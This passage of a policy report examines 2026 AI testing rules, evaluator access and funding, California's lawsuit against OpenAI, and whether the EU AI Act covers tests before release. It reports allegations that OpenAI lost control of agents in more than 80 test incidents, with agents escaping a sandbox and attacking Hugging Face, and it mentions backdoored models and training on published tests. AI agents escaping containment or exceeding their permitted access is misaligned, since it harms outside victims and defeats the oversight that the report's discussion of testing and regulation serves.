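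The federal order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns hacking. It requires agencies to develop classified benchmarks of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

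The order does not authorize compulsory licensing, but the law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), considers it significant as the administration's first direct involvement in testing frontier models before release. The order's benchmarks cover only one kind of danger, so a model could do well on them and still have a backdoor or fail one customer in ten.

### What official guidance adds

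Three pieces of voluntary guidance are more useful than these laws for deciding what to test. In 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) argued that AI red-teaming is part of test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), and that TEVV for AI is part of ordinary software testing. On this view, a company can take many of the other tests it needs from decades of software engineering instead of waiting for new ones.

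NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. For generative AI, it distinguishes supply-chain attacks, which include poisoned data and models, from direct prompting and from instructions hidden in outside material. A red team can use it as a checklist, but it isn't enough for planning a whole testing programme because it doesn't cover accidents.

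The international standard ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives organisations guidance on assessing an AI system's impact on individuals, groups and society, including when to do the assessment, what to record and when to repeat it. It sets no pass mark, so a customer who hears that a supplier follows the standard learns that an assessment took place but not whether its findings were acceptable.

### Company staff and paid evaluators

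A developer's own staff have access to the training data, the servers and every version of the model, so they are best placed to check for poisoning or theft. But they have a conflict of interest, because they work for the company that wants to sell the model. Contractors and independent evaluators have less of a conflict, but the developer controls what they can access and for how long.

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that some outside testers now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its request limit. Suppose a developer allows 1,000 requests a day and five groups share them equally. Each group can send 800 requests in four days. If none causes a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the failure rate. Four weeks of testing without a failure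 would lower that bound to about 0.05%.

Money is also short. EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a client wanted a harder hacking benchmark built on serious, unpublished software flaws. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and EquiStamp would have to bid against the Russian and North Korean governments. A benchmark with only ten of them would cost $500,000 to $1 million before any testing. One AI company suggested letting its model search the open internet for new flaws instead, which is alarming given the break-ins described in the previous section.

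Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on a company's "good side" because access is voluntary. Chan attributes the short deadlines and limited connections to this dependence. Evaluators can still report problems honestly. For example, OpenAI changed its model within days in response to SecureBio's finding about DNA screening. But an evaluator who expects to need access again next year may hesitate to publish a harsh report, and readers wouldn't know.

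### Government institutes

Governments don't depend on developers for income, but they too have lacked money and access. Jake Taylor helped set up the US government's AI testing body at NIST in 2023. He writes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that the team was excellent but had neither the funding nor the access to work inside the leading companies, and that it still has neither.

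The EU can now legally require developers to give it access to their models, a power that others lack. Since August 10, 2026, the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* has set out how developers must provide this access and how the Commission appoints independent experts. But the Commission has few people to use this power. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that 40 of the office's 140 employees work on AI safety. The UK's AI Security Institute has specialised testers and deep access to some models, but no law obliges companies to give it that access.

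Some evaluators think even a well-staffed test just before release comes too late. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. Taylor draws a similar argument from chip manufacturing, where measuring wafers at every step shows which step went wrong. The 2026 break-ins support both arguments, since the harm occurred before any release test could have prevented it.

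### Researchers without a contract

Many people who find flaws in AI products have no agreement with the developer. They are freer to publish than testers who do, but a company may suspend their accounts or sue them for breaking its terms of use. Longpre and colleagues, in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), propose three remedies: a standard form for reporting flaws, with rules for how researchers should behave; company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and promise not to take action against people who follow the rules; and a shared system that passes each report to every developer it may affect. The shared system would help with flaws found in several companies' models, like the one Sinha and colleagues described.

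The June 2026 order does not protect these researchers. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, with no exception for good-faith research. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but companies can still sue, and it is unclear whether the policy covers people who test chatbots for bias.

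A tester who checks whether an image generator will produce child sexual abuse material risks creating it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026, Official Journal of the European Union), which also postponed the high-risk rules, says its ban shouldn't prevent red-teaming to check a system's compliance where national law provides a defence. This allowance is narrow, because testers in countries without that defence are still at legal risk.

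### California's case against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. In the complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. The state relies on general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so it doesn't need to show that any law required a particular test. Fifteen states had already joined in demanding transparency from OpenAI, according to Pennsylvania's attorney general.

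California argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The two counts may be based on different definitions of an incident, and no court has ruled on the claim. If the state wins on this point, every developer will have a stronger reason to ensure its published account of its testing is complete.

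The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total $400,000, which might hardly trouble a company of OpenAI's size, although counting the people misled could produce a far larger sum. The state's other demands matter more. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

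Liability could encourage better testing, but CSET points out that this works only if companies expect to pay for harm and respond by testing more thoroughly. Harm from AI output is often hard to put a price on, and companies that don't have to reveal their tests may keep them secret even when they are liable. The Hugging Face case is easier than most because it has an identifiable victim. Harm from thousands of slightly wrong medical answers would be much harder to prove.

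### Does the EU Act cover tests before release?

The European Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October, its AI Office asked both companies for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they can't break out of. A company that breaks the EU AI Act can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

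The companies have a serious defence in Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market (the law firm Mishcon de Reya reprints the text). The European Commission's public guidance describes the exemption similarly. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", as Bot Mutiny relays in *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes a test and affects the EU market, which the Commission compares to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

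The wording of the Act gives each side something:

- The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research before they reach the market. That favours OpenAI, because most of the agents ran on a research model it never meant to release.
- Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from "the development" of their models. That favours the Commission, since the phrase would mean little if the Act ignored everything before release.
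- The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. This seems a weak argument against OpenAI, which intended to keep its agents in a sandbox.

The rest of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was already on sale in the EU in July, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on an exemption for work done before a model reaches the market. The companies' argument seems stronger for models that exist only for research, while the Commission's seems stronger for models already in use. If the courts read the exemption broadly, the Act will require developers to attack their own models but leave it to other laws to protect outsiders from the tests.

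### Should wider testing be compulsory?

The argument for making wider tests compulsory is that voluntary testing leaves too many of these choices to the developer. The strongest objections are the cost, the burden on small firms and the lack of agreed methods.

The cost of testing varies widely. Suppose a small firm wants to show that its product fails less than 0.1% of the time, and staff need two minutes to check each reply. Checking 3,000 replies would take 100 hours, which most firms selling an AI product to hospitals could afford. Building a new hacking benchmark or searching a frontier model for backdoors would cost far more. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* puts the cost of benchmarking advanced models in the millions. A law could reasonably require the largest developers to pay for such tests and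 give outsiders a minimum period of access, while requiring smaller firms to test only what they had built or changed.

Immature standards are a harder problem. The EU postponed its high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Without an agreed method, a firm can't know whether it has tested enough, and an inspector may accept any impressive number. But postponing requirements also gives companies less reason to develop testing methods.

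Taylor proposes that NIST publish tests for frontier models alongside the government's classified ones. Google DeepMind's CEO, Demis Hassabis, has suggested a standards body that the AI companies would pay for, but Taylor objects that this puts the measurement inside the institutions being measured. Taylor answers the worry that published tests help attackers by noting that the algorithms protecting government secrets are public. The comparison is only partly convincing. An encryption method stays strong after publication because its users keep their keys secret, but a developer can train a model on a published test. NIST could publish its methods and scoring rules and keep the questions private.

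Governments can also require testing when they buy AI. The Federation's memo recommends that the US Defense Department use its own red team to test models before awarding a contract, because suppliers don't know its classified threat models. Taylor proposes that agencies buy only systems that come with evidence of which limits were checked, how, and with what uncertainty. NIST has run a similar scheme for encryption products since 1995. A hospital has less bargaining power than the Pentagon, but it could ask a supplier for the same evidence, and for a list of what hasn't been tested, without waiting until December 2027.
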